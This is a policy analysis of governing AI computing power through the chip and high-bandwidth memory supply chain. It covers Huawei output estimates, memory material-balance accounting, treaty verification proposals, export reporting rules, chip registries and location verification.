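How much the exports would help China depends mostly on how many chips China makes itself, and estimates of that differ. IFP wrote that 1 million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s, so the H200s would provide only about 1.1 times as much as Huawei. Leaving out Huawei's chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory lowers the estimate to about 500,000 H100s and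 raises the ratio to two. Exports at the limit could therefore multiply China's new supply of computing power by five according to IFP's estimate, or only roughly double it according to Epoch AI's full count.

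## Can computing power be governed if the supply chain is partly hidden?

Outside estimates of Huawei's 2026 AI chip output differ by a factor of five. Whether compute governance can work despite that much uncertainty depends on why hardware seems like a good point of control and what a government wants to achieve by controlling it.

### The case for hardware

The first full statement of the case came from Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare computing power with the other ingredients of AI, such as data, algorithms and skilled researchers. Their argument comes down to five premises:

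1. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of computing power, both for training and for serving many users.
2. Large AI data centers are detectable, because they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw tens of megawatts.
3. AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
4. Computing power is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory.
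5. Only a few companies make AI chips and the machines needed to produce them.

If all five hold, a government that watches or restricts the chip supply can see who is able to develop the most capable AI and influence what they do.

Chips differ from software most sharply in excludability, the ability to stop someone from using them. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict an encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip has limited capacity, and its holder can unplug it. Concentrated supply makes the other properties more useful, because a government can start counting chips at a handful of factories and cut off a buyer by persuading a handful of sellers.

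Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that the supply chain may not stay concentrated. Their main examples of concentration are Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, not the memory makers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

Computing power is harder to govern when factories are hidden than when only their customers are. SK Hynix doesn't name its largest customers, but it is publicly known to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a government could send inspectors to its factories. Governments couldn't inspect an HBM factory they didn't know about.

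| Premise | Known maker, secret customers | Unknown maker |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs much computing power | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Detectable | Data centers are as visible as before | Data centers are as visible, but investigators don't know how many to look for |
| Excludable | Governments can still order the maker to stop selling | Governments can't cut off the supply |
| Quantifiable | The maker's records give the total | Every total is too low by an unknown amount |
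| Few makers | Unaffected | Weakened or false |

Most of the secrecy around HBM concerns customers, so the case for governing computing power through hardware remains largely intact. Smuggling weakens that case more, because Samsung and SK Hynix can say how many stacks they made but not where the stacks are after a few resales. Undeclared HBM production at the factories that Huawei allegedly controls would weaken it most, because inspectors could no longer calculate the world's total by adding up the known makers' output.

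### Plans that rely on the supply chain

Several researchers have since worked out how countries could use the supply chain to check on each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a detailed draft treaty. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

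To enforce the ban, countries would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The same rule would apply to any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it would cover eleven of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs regardless of their speed. Monitoring would start at the factories that make HBM and logic dies and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Any production that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop.

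The plan starts at the factory because data centers can be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a country could hide many sites of that size, and that new training methods may let it train one AI system across them. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

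*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into tracking new chips, finding undeclared chips that already exist, and preventing the misuse of monitored ones. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as AI needs less computing power. In the study they rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Tracking new chips avoids this problem because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory.

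Barnett's main concern in *The Closing Window* (2026) is that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. He recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain concentrated.

The four plans make somewhat different assumptions:

| Plan | Memory makers | Secret factories |
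|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Part of a narrow supply chain | Governments can probably prevent them for years by tracking key equipment, unless advanced AI makes new production methods possible |
| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors can monitor HBM production | Intelligence agencies and inspections on demand would have to find them |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM | They can't make leading AI chips today, but could become feasible as AI needs less computing power |
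| Barnett | A handful of suppliers | Small factories that could make AI chips are unlikely soon, because new manufacturing processes take decades to mature |

If CXMT's small quantities count, four companies now make HBM, not three. The plans don't require exactly three makers, only that the makers be few and known, and CXMT is known. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could visit CXMT as they would SK Hynix. If it didn't, the count would miss CXMT's HBM from the first day, and the gap would grow with CXMT's output.

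### Does the memory add up?

Nuclear inspectors use a method called material balance. They add up the material that a plant started with and received, subtract what it shipped, lost and still has, and see whether anything is missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares registers of AI chips to this kind of accounting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a similar check, in which inspectors would compare the number of chips that factories declare with production logs, customs papers and the records of large buyers.

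The method suits HBM because nearly all of it goes into AI hardware. For the whole world over one year, the balance is:

missing stacks = opening stock + working stacks made − stacks in finished chips − scrap − closing stock

An invented example shows how it works:

| | Memory stacks |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 3.0 million |
| Working stacks made | + 40.0 million |
| In finished AI chips | − 36.0 million |
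| Scrapped during packaging | − 2.5 million |
| Closing stock | − 3.3 million |
| Missing | 1.2 million |

The missing stacks are 3 percent of the year's production. At eight stacks per chip, they would be enough for 150,000 AI chips, or somewhat fewer if some packages failed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a packaging firm miscounting its scrap or both companies leaving a shipment in transit at the end of the year out of their stock.

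Whether a 3 percent error is acceptable depends on how many hidden chips would be dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the draft treaty's limit is 16 chips.

| Hidden chips that inspectors want to rule out | Memory stacks, at eight per chip | Share of 40 million |
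|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 800,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 0.2% |
| 17 | 136 | 0.0003% |

A balance with a 3 percent error therefore can't rule out even a very large secret cluster, and comparing totals could never enforce a limit of 16 chips. The balance also has to become more accurate over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, and the tolerable error would fall from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent.

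Repeating the balance every year would help separate mistakes from cheating. Suppose honest errors are typically about 1.2 million stacks a year in either direction. Over four years they would partly cancel out, typically adding up to about 2.4 million (1.2 million × √4). A cheater who took 1.2 million stacks every year would leave a gap of 4.8 million, which would be much harder to explain by chance. But by then the cheater would have enough memory for 600,000 chips.

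Memory stacks are easier to account for than plutonium, much of which passes through a plant as a liquid or powder that inspectors have to measure. Stacks are separate objects, and standard HBM stores a serial number in each one. Honest companies with good records could keep their accounting error far below 3 percent.

Scrap gives a dishonest company more room to hide memory. The example above starts with working stacks, so it leaves out the ones that fail. At a yield of 70 percent, roughly what SK Hynix reportedly achieves, makers have to start about 57 million stacks to get 40 million good ones, and 17 million fail. If they recorded 1.2 million of the good stacks as failures, the balance would not show that any memory was missing. A new factory would be even harder to audit, because inspectors wouldn't know what yield to expect. If CXMT's true yield were 30 percent and it declared 25 percent,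 a sixth of its good stacks would go unrecorded.

The draft treaty addresses this problem for finished chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Extending the rule to memory would mean keeping and then destroying millions of failed stacks a year under supervision. This would inconvenience memory makers, but a company that had removed good stacks and recorded them as failed would have to explain why it had fewer rejects than its records showed.

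### What else would a cheater have to hide?

Much of the secrecy around memory would disappear if inspectors had legal powers. Nvidia doesn't publish how much memory it buys from each maker, but a regulator could demand the figures. Legal powers help only if companies have the information requested, and many in BIS's survey of ordinary chips didn't. They should work better for HBM, because the memory makers and chip designers at least know who they are dealing with.

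Inspectors can also check the memory figures against other evidence. To use 1.2 million hidden stacks, a cheater would need at least 150,000 logic dies, a packaging firm to join them to the memory, and electricity. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so 150,000 similar chips would draw about 190 megawatts. That would be hard to hide in one place, but if the chips were split among 30 sites, each site would draw about 6 megawatts, which is less than satellites can reliably detect.

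Several imperfect checks can be effective together. Suppose that separate checks of memory, logic dies and electricity each have a 40 percent chance of missing a scheme to hide AI chips. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is about 6 percent (0.4^3). But they may not be independent. The packaging firm handles both the memory and the logic dies, so if it joined the scheme, it could falsify both sets of records to match.

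A secret memory factory would need equipment, materials and experienced staff, all of which can leave traces. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for the construction of new chip factories, controlling access to equipment and silicon wafers, and inspecting the factories. Scher and Thiergart would also track the hundreds to thousands of experts who know how to design or make advanced chips.

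Many plans for tracking chipmaking equipment focus on EUV machines because only ASML makes them. But CXMT makes HBM without them, since ASML can't sell them to China, so a treaty that tracked only EUV machines could miss a memory factory. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also register equipment for making HBM and for hybrid bonding. That would catch new purchases, but inspectors would still have to find the machines that Chinese companies already own or have learned to build.

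An unknown factory is probably less of a threat than a known one with a secret product. Chip factories are large and therefore hard to hide, and the dispute over Huawei's alleged network is mainly about who controls the factories. HBM starts out as DRAM on a wafer, so a company could use an ordinary DRAM factory as cover and have the dies stacked elsewhere. Satellite images wouldn't show the difference, but inspectors inside the factory could look for the equipment that makes through-silicon vias, which ordinary DRAM generally doesn't need.

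### What a memory count would miss

Even a perfect memory balance would not cover chips sold before it began. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

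That is nearly seven times the 150,000 chips in the invented memory example. Most of the million may be in the data centers of law-abiding companies that nobody has asked about their chips. But at that scale, old chips could be a bigger problem for a treaty than errors in counting new memory. Barnett is particularly worried about smuggled chips, because they may have no sales records. Governments that expect a treaty may also stockpile chips.

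An HBM balance would also miss AI chips that use other memory, such as LPDDR, which Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses. A balance for LPDDR would help little, because phones use so much of it that the amount in AI chips could be smaller than the rounding error. Inspectors would have to count the logic dies instead. The draft treaty would still cover the 950PR, because its limits apply to AI chips with any kind of memory.

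The most serious gap arises when a country refuses inspections. Nobody can calculate a material balance without knowing the opening stock, and a government that keeps inspectors out can declare whatever it likes. Even a country that joins a treaty may have AI chips at military sites that it doesn't want foreigners to see. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their mutual distrust, but he doesn't expect today's leaders to accept the same for AI unless they become much more worried about the technology.

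A deal between the United States and China wouldn't be enough to govern memory, because South Korea has the two largest HBM makers and Taiwan packages most AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The coalition would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside, and might eventually take stronger action to disrupt a dangerous AI project.

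### How much error can each goal tolerate?

Governments want to control computing power for different reasons. Ansari treats domestic regulation, agreements between two countries and treaties among many as separate cases because each needs different tools. The amount of hidden memory that is tolerable also differs between these cases and export controls, which aim to slow a rival down, and from one case to another.

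Export controls can slow a rival even if no one knows exactly how many chips it has. Their effect is the difference between the computing power the rival has and what it would have without them. The 150,000 chips from the example would add 10 percent to Huawei's 2026 output by the highest recent estimate of that output and 50 percent by the lowest. Either way, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia.

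Large errors can still lead to bad decisions, such as allowing exports because officials wrongly think the rival can already make its own chips. An exaggerated fear of smuggling could instead lead them to make controls too strict. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation. For memory, that could mean more Chinese factories that foreign governments can't inspect.

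Domestic rules can work even if regulators know almost nothing about who made the memory. A national regulator mainly needs to know who runs the large data centers and what they use them for. A few cloud companies own much of that computing power, and they already keep detailed records for billing. In 2023, a US executive order required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, but Ansari considers it evidence that such reporting is practical. Hidden memory would matter to a domestic regulator only if it suspected that someone was secretly building a large data center.

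A treaty to stop the development of dangerous AI has the smallest margin for error. The number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total, because one secret cluster could break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want verification to make violations far more expensive, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long.

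False alarms are also more dangerous under a treaty, since a wrong accusation could destroy it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5 percent chance that a country is cheating. A cheater would show a gap of 1.2 million stacks 80 percent of the time, and an honest country would show one 20 percent of the time because of ordinary errors. After finding such a gap, the inspectors should estimate the chance of cheating at only about 17 percent (0.04 ÷ 0.23). That estimate would justify a surprise inspection but not sanctions.

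Ansari finds that many of the tools most useful for treaties, such as meters built into the chips, are among the least developed. He argues that they don't have to make cheating impossible, as long as cheating leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. A memory balance could meet that standard if the countries with the main memory makers and packaging firms took part. Inspectors would use it to decide which factory to visit next. They would then need serial numbers and access to the building to check whether the stacks were really gone.

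## What would make the supply chain easier to check, and at what cost?

A memory balance needs sales figures from memory makers, and the United States has already asked chipmakers for similar information. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department published questions for companies that made or used chips and gave them until November 8 to answer. It asked producers about their inventories, order backlogs and delivery times. It also asked them to name the three largest customers for each of their main products and give each customer's share of sales.

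Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other ways to get the data. South Korea's trade minister told his American counterpart that the request was too broad and covered trade secrets. Taiwan's economy ministry promised to support companies that faced unreasonable demands, and TSMC said it would not give away its customers' confidential information.

The companies answered, but mostly without naming their customers. TSMC said its submission contained no customer-specific data. Korean news outlets reported that Samsung and SK Hynix also left out their customers and grouped their products into broad categories. Commerce received more than 150 responses and reported in January 2022 that the median chip user's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

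Totals were enough to measure a shortage, but export controls depend on knowing who the customers are. The episode doesn't show what would have happened if Raimondo had used compulsory powers. BIS later used them to survey Chinese-made chips, but it aimed that survey at US industry. SK Hynix makes most of its sales through its US subsidiaries, so it would find a similar order hard to ignore, but the South Korean government would probably object.

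### Reports from memory makers

BIS could ask memory makers for roughly what foundries already report about some of their customers. Each quarter, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would tell the agency how many HBM stacks of each generation they had sold, who bought them and which packaging firm received them. BIS would then know the total supply and the first buyer of nearly all the world's HBM. It would not see later resales, and CXMT would have no reason to take part.

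BIS does not require such reports, and the three chip bills Congress was considering in early December 2026 concern finished chips and chipmaking equipment. The paperwork would be light because companies already track their orders and would file twelve reports a year. But BIS would need staff to check the reports. AI Frontiers urges Congress to give the agency the $303 million the president requested, which would increase its budget by 60 percent.

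A single request for Samsung's old records might be more useful than the first year of new reports, because they could confirm or correct the estimate that it shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024.

Samsung and SK Hynix would have good reason to worry about a US agency holding their customer lists, since their main competitor, Micron, is American. BIS could reduce the risk by not asking for prices or technical details. Alternatively, the South Korean government could collect the reports and pass on only the totals and the names of unusual buyers, such as a trading company with no packaging business. The government would have to agree, and might want easier access to the Chinese market in return.

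A dishonest seller could also leave a sale out of its report. BIS could catch some omissions by comparing the reports with packaging firms' records, but others would probably come to light only if an insider talked. AI Frontiers supports paying whistleblowers from the penalties violators owe, as the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would do. The Senate passed that bill on May 20, 2026 without a recorded vote. The wtfvote.us page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as held at the desk, with no House vote.

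### Judging a package by its memory

A package with a weak processor can contain a lot of HBM without needing a license under entry 3A090. BIS could close this gap by requiring a license if either the processor or the memory exceeded a limit. The exporter would have to tell BIS who was buying the package, though not who made its memory.

BIS has already judged some finished chips by their memory. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that in April 2025 BIS required licenses for exports to China of Nvidia's H20, AMD's MI308 and "their equivalents". Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 has a processing score of only about 2,400, but its memory transfers 4,000 gigabytes a second. BIS imposed the requirement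 on particular companies instead of changing 3A090, so the gap remained for other companies.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 also sets a limit on memory bandwidth. BIS reviews applications for China case by case only if the chip's total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its processing score is below 21,000. The memory limit affects how BIS reviews an application but doesn't change whether the exporter needs a license. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule implemented President Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee.

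A new license requirement based only on bandwidth would cover too many products. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, for example, transfers about 1,800 gigabytes a second without any HBM. A better test would be whether the package contains memory that would need a license on its own, which sellers could usually check on the data sheet.

That test would still cover some networking chips, and their makers could reasonably say these chips have little to do with the Chinese AI chips BIS is worried about. BIS could exempt packages with only one or two stacks, though a buyer could then collect memory from many small packages. AI Frontiers suggests that BIS take the milder step of warning chipmakers and packaging firms to look out for orders that leave the memory easy to remove. A warning would spare ordinary products, but companies would have to judge for themselves what counts as easy to remove.

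The cost would also depend on how much warning BIS gave. After the sudden H20 restriction, Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion and AMD of up to $800 million, partly for chips they had already made. But Chinese companies used the four weeks before the 2024 HBM deadline to stockpile, so AI Frontiers recommends that BIS give as little notice as possible of future controls. A memory test for simple packages would probably cost much less than the H20 restriction, because legitimate trade in those packages is small.

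### Hardware bills of materials

A hardware bill of materials, or HBOM, is a list of the parts in a product that can also show who made each one. In September 2023, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a framework for writing these lists. A task force of officials and companies had developed the framework, which gives standard names to details such as a part's manufacturer. It also suggests what to include, depending on whether the buyer is worried about security, legal compliance or shortages.

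A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a list of a product's components that the seller gives to the buyer, so it would mainly help server makers and cloud companies that don't know whose memory they have. A regulator would see the list only if it asked the buyer for a copy.

CISA's framework is voluntary. In January 2026, the White House budget office told federal agencies to match their hardware checks to the risks they face and mentioned the framework as a resource they could use, but it didn't require suppliers to provide HBOMs.

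An ordinary HBOM might also be too general for an AI chip. If a designer has approved three memory makers for a product, a correct HBOM would name all three, but the owner of a particular chip wouldn't know which one made its memory stacks. The designer would need a separate record for each chip or batch, which it could create cheaply by copying the manufacturer's code and serial number from each stack's identification register.

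Lists for whole servers or cars would cost far more, because every supplier would have to ask its own suppliers. Sellers also object that a complete list would help competitors copy a design and would show customers where the seller could accept a lower price. To address this, the framework lets the buyer and seller agree on how much to include. That protects trade secrets, but a small buyer may lack the bargaining power to get the details it wants.

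A supplier could also put a false name on the list. But buyers could test a few samples, and a false entry would be written evidence of deception, so most suppliers would have reason to be careful.

### The federal ban on certain Chinese chips

The US government can make suppliers trace parts by refusing to buy products that contain prohibited ones. Starting December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of a December 2022 defense law will do this for chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. In February 2026, the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, proposed how to carry out the ban in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) and took comments until April 20.

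*FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, explains that the ban covers parts, products and services traceable to the three companies, with limited exceptions. The proposed rule would apply even to very small purchases and ordinary commercial products, according to the National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. A server with CXMT memory would therefore be off limits to a federal agency, but contractors would face no blanket ban on using one themselves.

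Suppliers would pass the information up the supply chain to the contractor, who would pass it to the government. *FAR Case 2023‐008 The Proposed Rule on Prohibiting Certain Semiconductor Products*, by Redstone GCI, a consulting firm for government contractors, describes new duties to certify products, disclose problems and review supply chains. The statute also gives contractors 60 days to tell the government if they learn or suspect that a part for a critical system contains a banned chip.

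A contractor can certify that a product contains no CXMT memory without saying who made the memory. This lets a chip designer keep its suppliers' shares secret, but the government would learn much less from the ban than from a full parts list. The ban has almost no bearing on Huawei's memory, because US agencies don't buy Huawei's AI chips.

Contractors would bear much of the cost. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* warns that contractors may have to find other suppliers or redesign products. Ward & Berry's *FAR Council issues proposed rule on semiconductor supply chain management* notes that an earlier draft of the rule would have prevented them from charging the government for replacing banned parts. The cost rises when memory is scarce, because contractors would then most want another supplier. AI Frontiers cites an estimate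 that DRAM costs rose by half in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

The statute limits the disruption. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2024), agencies can keep using products that were in their systems before the ban until those products reach the end of their life.

These certificates may not be reliable. Ward & Berry point out that the draft would have let contractors reasonably rely on their suppliers' statements without an outside audit, and one false statement could then pass through several honest companies. But most contractors couldn't afford an audit of every supplier, and a company that knowingly lies to the government about a product risks heavy penalties. The ban is likely to work reasonably well for memory, which few companies make, and less well for cheap chips whose buyers can't tell who made them.

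Politics could also weaken the ban. In February 2026, the Pentagon posted a new version of its separate list of Chinese military companies that omitted CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Removing the two companies from that list would not repeal Section 5949, which names them directly, but a contractor might put off an expensive redesign if it expected Congress to change its mind.

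### A registry of AI chips

Export paperwork usually describes one sale, but controlled chips can change hands many times. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that about $570 million worth of US chips reached Russia from Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022 despite sanctions. A registry could track AI chips beyond the first buyer. The designer would enter each chip's serial number, and every owner would report selling, moving or scrapping the chip.

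CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise, a seller might stop being responsible for a chip after selling it, while the new owner reported to a different body or to none.

The United States has no such registry. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have allowed but not required the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips with their locations and current users.

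The database would be fairly cheap, since 20 million chips is a small number of records for a modern computer system. Checking the records would cost more, but inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip, because the list would let them draw a random sample. Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. If inspectors picked 300 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300).

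The packaging firm could also record the serial numbers of the memory stacks inside each chip. BIS could then follow a stack from its maker into a finished chip and on to the chip's owner, which it can't do with current records. This would remove more of the secrecy around memory than any other measure here, but only for companies that took part. Huawei wouldn't, but if investigators found a registered stack in one of its chips, they could look up who had it last.

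A registry listing the location of every advanced AI chip would be very attractive to foreign spies and thieves. It could instead record only the country and the responsible company, and inspectors could ask the company for the exact building. That would make a leak less damaging, but it would also make it easier for an owner to move chips just before an inspection. The registry would also have little information about chips sold before it began, unless their owners had to register them too.

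### Checking where a finished chip is

Location checks test whether a chip is where the registry or the export license says it should be. In the most promising version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance (kilometers) = round-trip time (milliseconds) × 200 ÷ 2

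If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most about 200 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler who delayed the reply would only make the chip look farther away. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key so that another computer can't answer for it.

Nvidia already has software that makes such checks. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool uses data from the server as well as signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

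Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data center chips, or about half a percent of the world's leading AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement it announced, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article also cites CSET's estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

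The Chip Security Act would require companies that export advanced AI chips to track the chips' locations or monitor inventories of them, under rules that the Commerce Department would write. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Congress had not passed the package by December 6.

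The drafts leave the choice of method open. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by US-based companies, and signals to a trusted server among the methods Commerce might choose. Huizenga (2026), the bill's sponsor in the House, proposed first studying the possible methods in consultation with the public. CSET also favors letting companies try different methods before BIS picks one.

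However, flexibility could weaken the law. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a version from March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random. An owner who knows the date could bring missing chips back or borrow others. Commerce could fix this in its own rules by choosing serial numbers at random and giving little notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long; that version would give Commerce a year to introduce the requirement.

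Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" for a system that also includes physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. Either cost is probably small compared with the black-market trade the system would disrupt. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report of at least $1 billion in banned Nvidia chips on China's black market.

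Chip companies have questioned whether location checks would work at all. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a cosponsor, Representative Bill Foster, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because Nvidia is already using it on real chips.

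The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill says it doesn't require a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's operation. That answers the fear that Washington could turn off foreign customers' chips, but outside experts would still have to test the code for ordinary software bugs.

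Foreign buyers may not believe such assurances. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bill appears to have fed Chinese officials' suspicions about Nvidia's chips. If enough customers elsewhere shared those suspicions, sales would move to suppliers that US officials can't monitor. Senator Tom Cotton proposed a voluntary approach for Malaysia, in which chips with anti-smuggling features would get through customs faster (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). This would attract honest buyers, but smugglers would presumably accept slower customs clearance.

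A chip that stops responding to location checks may be the most useful signal for catching smugglers. The chip could be broken, switched off or in China, so BIS would have a reason to send an inspector but not to impose a penalty. CSET concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention.

Stronger hardware might eventually remove some of those shortcomings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a chip and its memory in an enclosure that erases the chip's secret keys if someone opens it, so that a chip whose memory had been removed could no longer prove its identity. Such enclosures would need years of development. Ansari cites an estimate that similar on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and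 that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

Even perfect location data wouldn't show who is using a chip over the internet. Nvidia now reportedly asks neoclouds for their customer lists before allocating them chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). The lists could help Nvidia spot Chinese companies behind an order. They also give a supplier with great market power its customers' most valuable commercial information, which is a reason to have a regulator or an independent auditor collect the lists instead.

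### Who should see the information?

Public reports would help outside researchers most, because their estimates of Huawei's output differ so much partly because they can't check anyone's memory sales. Public reports would also let journalists and other governments notice when an agency ignored a warning. If reports are confidential, the public may not know whether companies file them, as with the foundry reports.

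But publishing names would expose suppliers to retaliation. China has punished both Micron and TechInsights, although it cited security rather than disclosures as the reason. US officials could also use the published names to find Chinese suppliers to sanction. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's angry response in July to the plan to add the three chip bills to the defense bill. China could easily retaliate against a company that publicly helped enforce them.

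Customers' names and shipment details should therefore go to governments in confidence. Governments could publish totals after a delay, but even totals could expose a single company's sales. If only Samsung and SK Hynix sold HBM to a certain country, each could subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's. A yearly worldwide total would reveal much less, because each of the three large makers would learn only its two rivals' combined sales, which market researchers already estimate. Researchers could use that total to test their models without learning who bought the memory.

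Chinese companies may not be free to report to the US government, because China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. The law could also affect foreign-owned packaging plants in China, so their head offices would have to keep their own records outside the country.

### When stricter rules reveal less

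Reporting rules are hardest on small companies because much of the cost is fixed. If a supply-chain review costs $50,000, that is 5 percent of revenue for a company with $1 million in sales and 0.005 percent for one with $1 billion. Exempting small companies would help them, but smugglers often use small, newly founded companies. It is better to collect the information from the few companies that make HBM or package AI chips, and ask small buyers only for what nobody else knows, such as where they sent a chip.

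Rules can also discourage companies from asking questions. If a contractor must report any suspicion that a part is banned but may rely on its supplier's certificate, it gains nothing by investigating and may find something it has to report. The foundry due diligence rule avoids this by presuming that a chip is controlled until someone shows otherwise, which gives companies a reason to investigate. Applying the same presumption to every part in a server would stop a lot of harmless trade. It could work for HBM, because a seller who can't say where a memory stack came from is much more unusual.

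Finally, makers that comply may lose business to those that don't. Stricter reporting by Samsung and SK Hynix would make their memory harder for Huawei to get, giving Huawei more reason to invest in CXMT or its own factories. Much of that has already happened under existing controls, and confidential reports would add little as long as they didn't further restrict legal sales. A license requirement for packaged memory would have a greater effect, because it would close a route that BIS can at least investigate through Korean and Taiwanese companies and shift some of the demand to Chinese factories that BIS can't inspect.

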